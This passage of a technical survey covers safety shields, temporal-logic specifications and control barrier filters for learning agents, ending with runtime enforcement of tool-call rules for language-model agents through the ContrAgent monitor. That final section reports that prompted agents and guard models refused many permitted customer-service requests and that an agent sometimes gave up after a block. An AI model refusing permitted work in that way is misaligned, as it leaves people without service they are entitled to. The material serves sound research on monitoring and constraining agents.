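Anand and colleagues compare their work with a method by Avni and co-authors, which assigns costs to both bad behaviour and interference. The shield minimises the long-run average of

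λ · (cost of interference) + (1 − λ) · (cost of behaviour),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A high λ makes the shield reluctant to override the agent.

Suppose a learned traffic-light controller always gives the main road a green light. The behaviour cost at each step is the number of steps the side road has been waiting, capped at 5, and each override costs 1. With λ = 0.9, the best shield gives the side road a green light every fourth step, at an average cost of 0.375, compared with 0.5 if it never overrode the controller.

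With λ = 0.95, however, never overriding carries a penalty of 0.25, lower than that of any schedule of overrides, so the shield with the lowest penalty leaves traffic on the side road waiting forever. The method therefore guarantees a liveness property only if delay is penalized heavily enough relative to interference.

### Strategy templates

A shield for safety can list the allowed actions in each state. This doesn't work for liveness, because an action may be harmless a hundred times and still violate the specification if the agent repeats it forever. Anand and colleagues therefore use a **strategy template**, which restricts how often the agent takes certain actions:

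- The agent must never take an **unsafe** action.
- It may take a **co-live** action only finitely many times.
- A **live group** is a set of actions, each tied to a state. If the agent keeps returning to those states, it must keep taking actions from the group.

Every policy that follows the template satisfies the specification. A program computes the template by solving a parity game. The computation uses the possible transitions but not their probabilities. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) explain in a longer version of the paper that computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as finding a single winning strategy.

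The shield works with agents that assign a probability μ(a) to each action a. For each live group, it counts the visits to the group's states since the agent last took one of its actions. For each co-live action, it counts how often the agent has taken it. At every step, the shield then does the following:

1. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to 0.
2. It adds γ · count to the probability of each action in a live group and subtracts γ · count from that of each co-live action.
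3. It replaces negative values with 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold θ, and rescales again.

The parameter γ determines how quickly the pressure builds up, and users can change it while the agent runs.

Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger. At a junction, it chooses "work" with probability 0.9 and "charge" with probability 0.1, and "charge" forms a live group. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, the probability of charging rises as follows:

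| Visits since the last charge | Probability of "charge" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 170 | 1 |

With the shield, the robot charges within its first ten visits about 99% of the time, compared with 65% without it. The threshold provides the strict guarantee by removing "work" altogether after 170 visits without charging, or after 17 visits if γ = 1.

Co-live actions let an enforcer ensure that, from some point on, the car stays in its lane. An enforcer that can only hold actions back cannot ensure this. If the agent's probability of leaving the lane starts at 0.3 and γ is 0.1, that probability falls to 0 after the car has left the lane three times.

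Anand and colleagues prove that every shielded run that starts in the winning region satisfies the specification. If the template treats the environment as random rather than adversarial, the guarantee holds with probability 1. They also prove that when the parameters γ and θ are small enough, the shield barely changes the probability of any fixed-length beginning of a run that could still satisfy the specification. The designer can therefore keep interference low at first, but the agent may then take longer to complete its task.

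### Testing strategy templates

In the first experiment, a robot trained to collect reward in a grid also had to keep visiting a goal region. Across 383 random grids, higher values of γ led to more visits and less reward, and the reward fell more steeply when the goal was far from the rewards. As a baseline, Anand and colleagues made the robot's choices more random, but the number of visits always stayed low.

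The second experiment used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook together. The specification required them to keep producing soups that met additional recipe requirements. The games had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing the template took up to about an hour.

The third used LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that the agent had learned to land safely, though not necessarily on the landing pad. Computing an exact template was impossible because the spacecraft's state has eight continuous variables. The shield instead used a 60 × 60 grid of positions and assumed that each action moves the spacecraft by one cell. This is far from the real dynamics, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The results over 200 runs were still good:

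| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| Strategy template | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield kept the spacecraft from leaving the area or landing outside the pad, but did not steer it towards the pad.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Tasks for physical systems usually involve distances and times. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued signals and gives each temporal operator a time interval. For example, F[0,5] φ means φ is true at some moment in the next five seconds, and G[0,5] φ means φ is true throughout those five seconds. Each basic statement has the form h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state and h measures a margin.

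STL also has a **robustness score**, written ρ, which measures how well a signal satisfies a formula. A positive score means that the signal satisfies the formula and a negative score means that it doesn't. The score at time t follows from these rules:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | minus the score of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the higher of the two scores |
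| G[a,b] φ | the lowest score of φ from t + a to t + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest score of φ from t + a to t + b |

Take the task "get within 1 metre of the target within 5 seconds". If r is the distance to the target, the formula is F[0,5] (1 − r ≥ 0). Suppose a sensor measures the distance once per second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance r (m) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
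| Margin 1 − r (m) | −5.0 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The highest margin is 0.3, so the robot completed the task with 0.3 metres to spare. The formula would still be true if every distance were off by up to 0.3 metres. With a deadline of 3 seconds, the score would be −0.8.

If the robot must also stay at least half a metre from a wall and its closest approach is 0.6 metres, that requirement scores 0.1. The whole specification then scores 0.1, since "and" takes the lower score. Units matter when a formula combines different quantities, because taking the lower score can mean comparing a margin in metres directly with one in metres per second.

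### Barriers that tighten over time

A control barrier function can enforce a deadline if its safe set shrinks over time. Let b(x, t) be non-negative in the states that are still acceptable at time t. The filter still requires db/dt ≥ −αb, but db/dt now includes ∂b/∂t, the rate at which b changes with x held fixed.

Suppose a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s has to get within 1 metre of a target within 5 seconds. At time t it can still succeed if its distance is at most 1 + 2(5 − t), so a suitable barrier function is

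b = 1 + 2(5 − t) − r.

With α = 1/s, the condition requires the robot to approach the target at a speed of at least 2 − b. If the robot starts 6 metres away and the agent never moves, the filter produces the following run:

| Time (s) | Largest acceptable distance (m) | Actual distance (m) | Required speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 6.00 | none |
| 1.5 | 8 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.79 | 0.79 |
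| 3 | 5 | 4.55 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.84 | 1.84 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.94 |

The filter does not intervene for the first 1.5 seconds, then gradually takes control from the agent. Unlike in the two-state example, waiting now has a drawback, because b falls by 2 metres for every second the robot stands still.

Finding a barrier function for a more complicated formula is harder. *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2021) gives a systematic construction for a fragment of STL. Formulas with "or" are difficult because the natural choice, the higher of two barrier functions, has a kink where they cross. *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (2022) extends the theory to functions with kinks.

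In *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025) explain that earlier barrier methods cover only fragments of STL and struggle with nested temporal operators. They first search for a tube, a ball whose centre and radius change over time, such that every path inside it satisfies the formula. In one example, a robot must reach a target within 6 seconds while avoiding an obstacle. The tube passes around the obstacle and enters the target in time, and a barrier function keeps the robot inside the tube.

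A program searches for the tube by checking its radius and the robustness of paths inside it at finitely many sample points. These checks could miss a problem between samples, so the method requires a safety margin that depends on the distance between samples and on how quickly the tube and the robustness score can change. If the margin is large enough, the guarantee covers all points.

The tube commits the robot to one way of completing the task. If the tube passes to the left of an obstacle, the filter won't let the robot pass on the right, even if there is plenty of time. The robot must also be physically able to follow the tube.

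### Several tasks and moving targets

Separate barrier functions for several tasks can fail to account for the total time the tasks need. Suppose a robot on a straight track must visit point A, 10 metres to its left, and point B, 10 metres to its right, within 12 seconds. At its top speed of 3 m/s, visiting both takes 10 seconds, so it can wait for at most 2 seconds.

After 8 seconds of waiting, each point is still within reach, so both barrier functions are positive. But with α = 1/s, one condition now requires the robot to move left at 1 m/s or more, and the other requires it to move right at least that fast. No input satisfies both conditions, and the robot lost the ability to complete both tasks 6 seconds earlier.

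*Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) addresses tasks like these, which must share a time interval. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026), Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray build on this line of work to enforce STL tasks while an agent learns, including visits to moving targets whose future paths are unknown.

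Their method first finds an order in which the robot can complete all the tasks on time. It then gives each task a barrier function that measures spare time:

spare time = time left − (worst-case length of the route up to this task) / (top speed − strongest disturbance).

The time left accounts for the deadlines of later tasks. In the example with A and B, there are initially 2 seconds to spare for the second visit, so the filter makes the robot leave in time.

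For a moving target, the worst-case distance assumes that the target moves away at full speed until the deadline. Suppose a charger is 20 metres away and can move at 0.5 m/s, and the robot has 30 seconds to reach it. The worst-case distance is 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 metres. If the robot's top speed is 2 m/s and disturbances can slow it by 0.5 m/s, it needs about 23 seconds (35/1.5), which leaves about 7 seconds to spare.

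At each step, the filter finds the smallest correction to the agent's input that satisfies the barrier condition for the task with the least spare time. If the robot's speed limit makes this impossible, the filter relaxes the condition by an amount ε, at a high penalty. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the robot is then late by at most ε/α. But the filter computes ε as it runs, and the theorem sets no upper limit on ε, so the designer doesn't know the maximum delay in advance.

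They tested the method on two specifications in simulated episodes of 300 time steps:

- The robot has to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, or G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger 1 ∨ charger 2). It satisfied this specification in 99.56% of cases during learning.
- The robot has to reach two randomly moving targets, each in its own time window, and stay at each for 10 steps. It also has to visit a moving charger at least every 110 steps. It satisfied this specification in 95.2% of cases.

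Most failures were late arrivals. In both tests, the agent earned less reward than an agent without a specification because it had to spend time away from the rewarding area.

The method assumes that the robot can move in any direction at up to its top speed without turning or accelerating first. A car would need a different calculation of travel times, for example one that includes turning time.

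### Value functions as filters for whole specifications

So and colleagues extend Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to temporal logic by defining the value of a history as the best robustness score that future actions can still achieve. Q(history, a) is the best score still achievable after the agent takes action a. Like the least restrictive controller, their filter applies the agent's action if Q(history, a) ≥ 0. Otherwise, it applies the action with the highest Q.

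If the specification is achievable at the start, the filter keeps it achievable, but the agent may still never complete its task, as the two-state example shows. The filtered run does satisfy the specification if every "until" in the specification has a time limit, as So and colleagues prove. "Eventually" (F) counts as a form of "until", so F[0,60] arrived meets this condition but F arrived doesn't.

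One test of the filter used a small Crazyflie drone that flew between grid cells. The drone had to reach a worksite within 50 steps, keep returning to both the wood and the saw, fetch a key before passing through any door, and avoid obstacles. The agent's own policy only steered it toward the worksite. The drone satisfied the specification with the full filter, but crashed or got stuck with no filter or with one that enforced only safety.

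This specification contains tasks without a time limit, such as returning to the saw, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the result. In a simulation, one agent's goal was to fetch coffee while the other followed the specification, and the two had to stay exactly two cells apart. A safety-only filter led to a deadlock.

The method handles LTL formulas with nested "until" operators and many combinations of tasks that the agent has to complete once or repeatedly, but it allows only limited nesting inside "always". For example, it can't handle G(p₁ ∨ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃)), which says that whenever p₁ is false, p₂ must eventually become true, followed by p₃. The method also requires deterministic dynamics and no opponent.

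### Which formulas each method covers

The methods also differ in what happens when the agent can't complete all its tasks. For example, an agent could keep returning to A forever or eventually stay at B forever, but it can't do both. Strategy templates for the two tasks would conflict, because the agent would have to keep leaving B for the first task and eventually stop leaving it for the second.

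| Method | Source | Specifications covered | If the tasks conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy templates | Anand and colleagues | All LTL formulas, for finite models | No guarantee outside the combined winning region |
| Tubes | Das and colleagues | All STL formulas with finite time intervals | No valid tube exists |
| Spare-time barriers | Yüksel and colleagues | STL formulas with finite intervals and at most two nested temporal operators | No feasible order at the start, or late arrival if the problem appears later |
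| Value functions | So and colleagues | Many LTL formulas, but with guaranteed completion only for tasks with time limits | The filter picks the action with the highest achievable score |

A conflict can also arise while the agent is running. Anand and colleagues let users add tasks at runtime by combining the new task's template with the existing one. The guarantee still holds only if the agent can complete all the tasks together from its current state. In many robotics problems this is easy to ensure, because the robot can retrace its path and reach any goal from any safe position. But a drone with a limited battery may already have flown too far to take on another delivery.

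## How does enforcement affect what an agent learns?

An enforcer changes which actions reach the environment, so it changes the experience an agent learns from. A shielded agent loses no training time to crashes, but it may learn from misleading or incomplete data. How much this matters depends on how the enforcer corrects actions and what the learning algorithm records about each correction.

### Convergence behind a fixed shield

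Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they find an optimal policy in any MDP, given enough time. The proof still applies if the shield and the environment together form an MDP. Suppose a post-shield executes the action C(s, a) when the agent requests a in state s. For the agent, the transition probabilities are then

P′(s, a, s′) = P(s, C(s, a), s′),

and the rewards change in the same way. A pre-shield produces an MDP with fewer actions in some states.

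Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this argument depends on two conditions. The shield must always answer the same request in the same state in the same way, or at least with the same probabilities, and the agent must observe the shield's memory as well as the environment. In the water tank, for example, a request to close the valve can have different effects at the same water level because of the three-second rule, and an agent that observed only the level couldn't tell these situations apart.

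Shields that change during training don't meet the first condition, so the proof applies only once the shield has stopped changing. Examples are the adjustable relative shield of Jansen and colleagues and the online shield of Heck and colleagues. Many algorithms that use neural networks have no convergence proof in the first place, so the argument gives no guarantee for them.

An agent that does converge finds the best policy the shield allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy. The slippery-road shield, for example, keeps the car from parking directly in front of the wall, however long it trains. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) disputes the common view that filters necessarily limit final performance. It proves that an agent trained without knowledge of the filter can perform as well in the long run as one trained with the constraints in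 mind, as long as every action passes through the filter. The slippery-road example shows that this can hold only if the filter is permissive enough to allow the best safe policy.

### Masked choices

With a pre-shield, the agent makes every choice itself. If its policy assigns a probability to each action, the mask sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the others. Suppose the car's policy at (5, 2) assigns 0.5 to accelerating, 0.3 to holding its speed and 0.2 to braking. The dry-road mask forbids accelerating there, so the car holds its speed with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4.

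The learning algorithm has to apply the mask to its updates as well. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action and moves it towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions in the next state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) restricts this maximum to the allowed actions. Without the restriction, a forbidden action with a high initial estimate could make the states leading up to it look better than they are. The agent never tries the action, so no experience would correct the estimate.

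Several popular algorithms have masked versions, including proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-networks. Masking works poorly if the enforcer can verify only one or two actions as safe, because the agent then has few actions to compare.

### Which action gets the credit?

Suppose the car requests acceleration at (5, 2), a post-shield brakes instead, and the environment returns a reward r. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record this step, where p is a penalty for the correction:

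| Method | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|
| Requested action | "accelerate" earned r |
| Requested action with a penalty | "accelerate" earned r − p |
| Executed action | "brake" earned r |
| Both | "brake" earned r, and "accelerate" earned r − p |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the executed action, since that action produced it. This suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. On-policy algorithms expect data from the agent's current policy, so Krasowski and colleagues consider it better to credit the requested action when using them. Crediting only the executed action leaves the agent's estimate for an overridden action, such as "accelerate", unchanged, so the agent may keep requesting it.

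Crediting the requested action is consistent with the combined MDP, in which "accelerate" at (5, 2) has the same effect as braking. But a neural network may generalise what it learns there to similar states where accelerating has its usual effect.

When a shield corrects an agent's action, the action the agent requested can be assigned either the resulting reward or a punishment. Alshiekh and colleagues considered both, but neither guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so they keep the shield on after training. They tested a robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent. The robot submitted either one action or a ranked list of three, with or without a penalty for corrected actions. Only the robot that submitted three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path. A ranked list also lets the agent update its estimates for several actions at once.

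### When projection hides the gradient

Projection creates a different problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call **action aliasing** in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Several unsafe actions have the same outcome and earn the same reward, however far they are from being safe. For example, if the continuous car is at d = 5 and v = 2 and must stay at least 0.1 from the wall, the highest safe acceleration is about 0.63, and projection maps every request between 0.63 and 1 to that value.

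Most algorithms for continuous actions improve a policy by following a gradient, which measures how a small change in the action would affect the return. Suppose a car's best acceleration is 0.2, but the policy requests 0.9 and the enforcer reduces it to 0.63. A request of 0.85 would also be reduced to 0.63, so the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't improve.

With several action variables, only part of the gradient disappears. The robot in the earlier example may move towards a wall at a velocity of at most 0.5. If it requests (1, 0.4), where the first number is its velocity towards the wall, and the best velocity is (0.2, 0.1), it can learn the second number but receives no information about the first. It ends up requesting (1, 0.1), and the filter executes (0.5, 0.1). In a corner, where two limits apply at once, both parts of the gradient can vanish.

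Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including a projection filter in training:

- The filter is part of the **environment**. The critic, a network that estimates the return from each action, learns about requested actions. A perfect critic would give all requests from 0.63 to 1 the same value.
- The filter is part of the **policy**. The critic learns only about executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection to find out how to change the request. For the car, this derivative is zero at every unsafe request.

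The best achievable return is provably the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, such as A2C, every update is also the same, because the critic estimates only the values of states. The two versions differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, whose critics must compare actions. When the filter is part of the environment, the effect of action aliasing depends on the critic's accuracy. An imperfect critic may have a slope where a perfect one would be flat, and that slope may point in a useful direction. When the filter is part of the policy, the lost part of the gradient is exactly zero. In the experiments, action aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy.

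### Penalties for corrections

If the filter is part of the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract

w · ‖requested action − executed action‖²

from the reward, where w sets the strength of the penalty. For the car, the penalty shrinks as the request falls from 0.9 towards 0.63, so the policy has a gradient that leads back to the safe range. Inside that range the penalty is zero and the ordinary gradient takes over.

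A constant penalty for every correction would be as flat as the original reward. This fits earlier results that Markgraf and colleagues summarise, in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with constant penalties or none. Later experiments on real quadrotors had the same result.

A penalty in the reward doesn't solve the problem if the filter is part of the policy, because the algorithm still multiplies the gradient by the projection's zero derivative. Designers can instead add the size of the correction to the policy's loss, the quantity that training minimises. Ju and colleagues use such a term, called an anticipation loss, for their walking robot. Smaller corrections also make their filter more accurate, because it relies on a linear approximation around the requested action.

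The extra loss term covers only the current correction. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to estimate the penalties for future corrections, which makes the method more like adding a penalty to the reward. With suitable remedies, treating the filter as part of the policy matched or outperformed treating it as part of the environment on a range of tasks. However, treating it as part of the policy requires a differentiable filter and more computation.

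Penalties also change the agent's objective. If the best policy runs close to a safety limit, an agent that is penalized for every correction may learn to stay farther away. This may explain why penalties led to a worse path in the 15 × 9 grid. The robot there learned a separate value for each action, so it didn't need the penalty to supply a gradient.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

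The three corrections also affect which actions an agent can explore. Suppose the continuous car requests accelerations uniformly at random between −1 and 1. At d = 5 and v = 2, about 18% of its requests exceed the limit of 0.63.

| Correction | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|
| Projection | 18% of the executed actions are exactly 0.63. |
| Replacement with full braking | The car brakes fully in 18% of cases. |
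| Replacement with a random safe action | The executed actions spread evenly over the safe range. |
| Masking by rescaling | The agent's choices spread evenly over the safe range. |

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three corrections with five learning algorithms on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average, although it is the simplest, and penalising the agent for corrections improved the results further. Random replacements encourage exploration, which may have helped, but they also make it harder for the agent to exploit what it has learned.

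The masking method in this benchmark was at a disadvantage because it was the first version for continuous actions and required the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. For the car, it would allow accelerations only from −0.63 to 0.63, which rules out full braking. In states where the car must brake hard to avoid the wall, no safe range with that centre exists.

The choice of tasks may also have affected the ranking. Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a safe resting point, so it has little reason to go near the limits. Results could differ for a car that has to park as close to the wall as possible. The study by Markgraf and colleagues covers only projection, so it doesn't settle the ranking. But it supports the finding about penalties, and it shows that an agent trained with projection can perform poorly because of a missing gradient, which a designer can fix.

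### Faster learning or lost exploration?

Shields speed up learning most when accidents end many episodes before the agent earns any reward. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested this in six grid environments where agents can't observe the full state. In one, a maze with hidden traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the exit in about 47 steps with one. A shielded learner therefore receives useful rewards from the start, while an unshielded one must first survive long enough to earn them.

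Large penalties for accidents can also make unshielded agents too cautious. In another of these environments, an agent must cross a grid and avoid patrolling robots. It receives 1,000 for reaching its goal, −1,000 if a robot catches it and −1 for each step. The agent learned to stay in a corner until the episode ended after 100 steps, for a total of −100, whereas the best policy receives about 991.

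The experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues show similar benefits:

- A simulated car learned to drive around a block faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
- In a Pac-Man-like maze, the shielded agent cleared the game from the first episode.
- For the water tank, agents with and without a shield all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones got there much sooner.

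A shield helps less if it rarely intervenes or if avoiding danger isn't the main difficulty. In one of the environments studied by Carr and colleagues, an agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. A random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. The shield made little difference to trained agents because it often left all actions available, the actions it blocked would rarely have led to a collision, and it didn't guide the agent toward the exit.

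Shields can slow learning by keeping the agent out of states it could learn from. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise. A restrictive shield can also exclude the best route. The article's two drone demonstrations, both using masked PPO, show a benefit and a drawback. In the first, the task described earlier with a hostile second drone, the shield made learning much faster.

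In the second demonstration, the drone delivers a package in a grid with buildings and wind. In each cell, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The shields look 20 steps ahead and limit the collision risk to 0, 0.03 or 0.05.

| Shield | Route the agent learned |
|---|---|
| None | The shortest route, through a narrow gap, with a relatively high risk of collision |
| Risk limit 0.03 or 0.05 | Between the buildings, but slightly farther from the walls |
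| Risk limit 0 | All the way around the building, the longest route |

The agents with risk limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded agent or the one that could take no risk. Their shields removed the most dangerous routes from the search but left an efficient one. The zero-risk agent took a detour around the building, which lowered its final reward.

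An unshielded agent can learn to earn a reasonable reward without learning to be safe. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross slippery ground next to lava, where it slipped with probability 0.1. It received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. On average over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Agents with shields set to risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early on and fell in only a few times.

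### Removing the shield after training

An agent that has always trained with a mask has never experienced the consequences of forbidden actions. The masked car, for example, has never accelerated at (5, 2), but accelerating may have worked well farther from the wall. If its network generalises from those states, the car may accelerate into the wall once the mask is removed.

There are still reasons to remove a shield. It may be too cautious for a task in which violations are unfortunate but not dangerous, and an agent without a shield is easier to analyse formally. Carr and colleagues compared two ways of removing a shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. They either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell over time. The table shows the number of violations, counting at most one per episode, averaged over the six environments.

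| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes contained a violation. Removing it gradually worked much better. The agent occasionally experienced the penalty for an unsafe action while the shield still blocked most such actions. This protection partly explains the low number of violations during learning, but the agent also committed far fewer afterwards. Five violations are still too many in settings where one would be disastrous.

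Combining the filter with a safety term in the reward can also make an agent less dependent on the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) compares this with using a barrier-function filter alone, in more than 1,000 random environments. The agent trained with only the filter did well while the filter was active, but much worse without it. The agent trained with both could still reach its goal without a filter.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead uses the same filter during training and deployment. The robot experiences what happens when the filter corrects it and learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. Ju and colleagues warn that if a filter is added only at deployment, its corrections can lead the robot into situations unlike those it trained on.

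### Putting the specification into the reward

A designer can also turn the specification into a reward and train without an enforcer. For STL, the obvious reward is the robustness score, but this score depends on the whole history, so to learn from it an agent may need to remember every state that could still affect it. For the rule "return to the centre within 30 steps", this can mean storing 30 past states.

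Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, replace this history with an automaton and clocks. For the 30-step rule, the agent only needs to know whether it still has to return and how much time has passed. At each step the agent earns a small reward r if the automaton is in an accepting state, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting states and 1 − r² in the others, so the highest possible return is

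r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + … = 1.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1. Below 1, policies with nearly the same return can satisfy the specification with different probabilities. For example, with the specification F arrived and r = 0.1, a car that always arrives after ten steps has a return of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A car that arrives immediately in 90% of runs and violates the specification by never arriving in the other 10% also has a return of 0.90.

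The control tasks used to test the method require a position x to rise above 3, then fall below −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. In the full version, x must also return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit. Agents trained with the new rewards learned faster and satisfied long specifications more often than agents trained with robustness scores.

The theorem applies to the finished policy, so the agent can still leave the range from −6 to 6 while it learns. Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that training finds a policy with the highest return, and Krasowski and colleagues add that trained agents can fail in situations unlike those they trained on. However, a logic-based reward needs no model of the environment, and it gives the agent a reason to complete its tasks, which a safety shield doesn't. If a model of how x moves is available, a designer can combine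 the two methods, using a shield to keep x within its limits and the reward to teach the agent to make the visits.

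## How is enforcement applied to language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as those for looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund. Each call names a tool and supplies its arguments. The list of tools is finite, but an argument can be any amount or any text, so an enforcer can't store a table of allowed calls. The enforcer usually has no model of the environment either, because nobody can list in advance what a customer will write or what a web page will contain.

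Most enforcers for language-model agents judge the trace of tool calls, which can reveal problems that are not visible in the result. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares two runs that end with the same answer. In one, the agent searched for evidence and read a file before answering, and in the other it retrieved nothing. Only the second run violates a rule that requires a search before an answer.

Without a model of the environment, an enforcer can't compute a winning region, so in general it can't guarantee that the agent will always have a permitted action. It can still block the next tool call, as Schneider's halting enforcers do.

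### A refund rule in ContrAgent

ContrAgent is the tool-call monitor by Xiao and colleagues that blocks only permanent violations. In their main example, an approval has to come before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. The rule can be written as

(¬Call(refund) U Call(approve)) ∧ G(Call(refund) → Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42).

ContrAgent has a fixed vocabulary of predicates. For example, Call(refund) is true at a step if the agent calls the refund tool, and Num(refund, amount) is the number in that call's "amount" field. Other predicates test a tool's result, the caller's permissions or the number of calls so far. A short program evaluates each predicate, so the check never depends on a language model's judgement.

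The formula uses LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces, because every session ends. "Eventually" then means "before the session ends", and X φ is false at the last step because no step follows it.

An automaton for the rule needs three states: no approval yet, approval given, and rule broken. It reads only whether each predicate is true. Refunds of $43 and $4,000 therefore cause the same transition, and the automaton stays finite although the amounts are unlimited. The table shows one session.

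| The agent proposes | The rule would then be | ContrAgent's response |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | unsatisfied so far | allow |
| Refund $30 | permanently violated | block |
| Get approval | satisfied so far | allow |
| Refund $50 | permanently violated | block |
| Refund $40 | satisfied so far | allow |

U requires an approval, so a session that ended after the lookup would break the rule even if the agent never attempted a refund. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem in a similar policy by adding "or the agent never issues a refund" to the formula.

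A rule in ContrAgent can also include an assumption about the environment, such as that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. If the assumption fails permanently, ContrAgent attributes the problem to the environment rather than the agent. It can withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but it can't undo what the tool has already done.

### Blocked calls and unfinished obligations

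When ContrAgent blocks a call, it deletes the call from the monitored trace and sends the agent a message that names the rule. The message can include the missing step, such as checking the refund policy first. The designer can also have ContrAgent substitute a safe call or pass the decision to a person.

Obligations are harder to enforce because, with a rule like G(refund → F confirm), a missing confirmation is never a permanent violation while the session continues, so ContrAgent has nothing to block. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of the missing confirmation. If the agent still doesn't send one, ContrAgent records a failure.

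A stricter rule, G(refund → X confirm), requires a confirmation at the step right after each refund. ContrAgent then rejects every other call until the agent confirms, but it can't force the agent to continue the session.

Because ContrAgent checks each rule separately, an agent can reach a state where no action is allowed. Suppose one rule requires an email to the customer directly after a refund, and another forbids emails to unverified addresses. If the address is unverified, both rules allow the refund, because neither is permanently violated yet. At the next step, the first rule rejects every action except the email, which the second rule rejects.

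Xiao and colleagues check in advance whether some trace satisfies all the rules together. The check detects no conflict here, because the agent could satisfy both rules by verifying the address before the refund. A shield that solved one game for both rules would forbid the refund until the agent had verified the address.

ContrAgent can also detect violations too late, because it uses formula progression, which doesn't always recognise a permanent violation immediately. If the call that caused the violation is irreversible, blocking a later step doesn't help.

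### How ContrAgent performs

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a collection of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Each task comes with a written procedure that either permits or forbids what the customer wants. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action doesn't happen. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and ran 40 tasks per domain.

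| Safeguard | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model as a guard | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The unguarded agent's 32% doesn't measure disobedience, because its prompt didn't include the procedure. The prompted agent and the guard model are more useful comparisons. Both were about as safe as ContrAgent but refused many permitted requests. The gap widened with the number of constraints. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent had a success rate of 18%, compared with 100% for ContrAgent.

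With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety under prompting fell from 94% to 45%. With ContrAgent, safety stayed at 98% because the check doesn't depend on the agent's model, but success fell to 68%. An enforcer can stop a weak agent from breaking rules without making it better at the task. Even the stronger agent sometimes gave up after a block instead of retrying, which lowered success in the healthcare domain from 90% to 83%.

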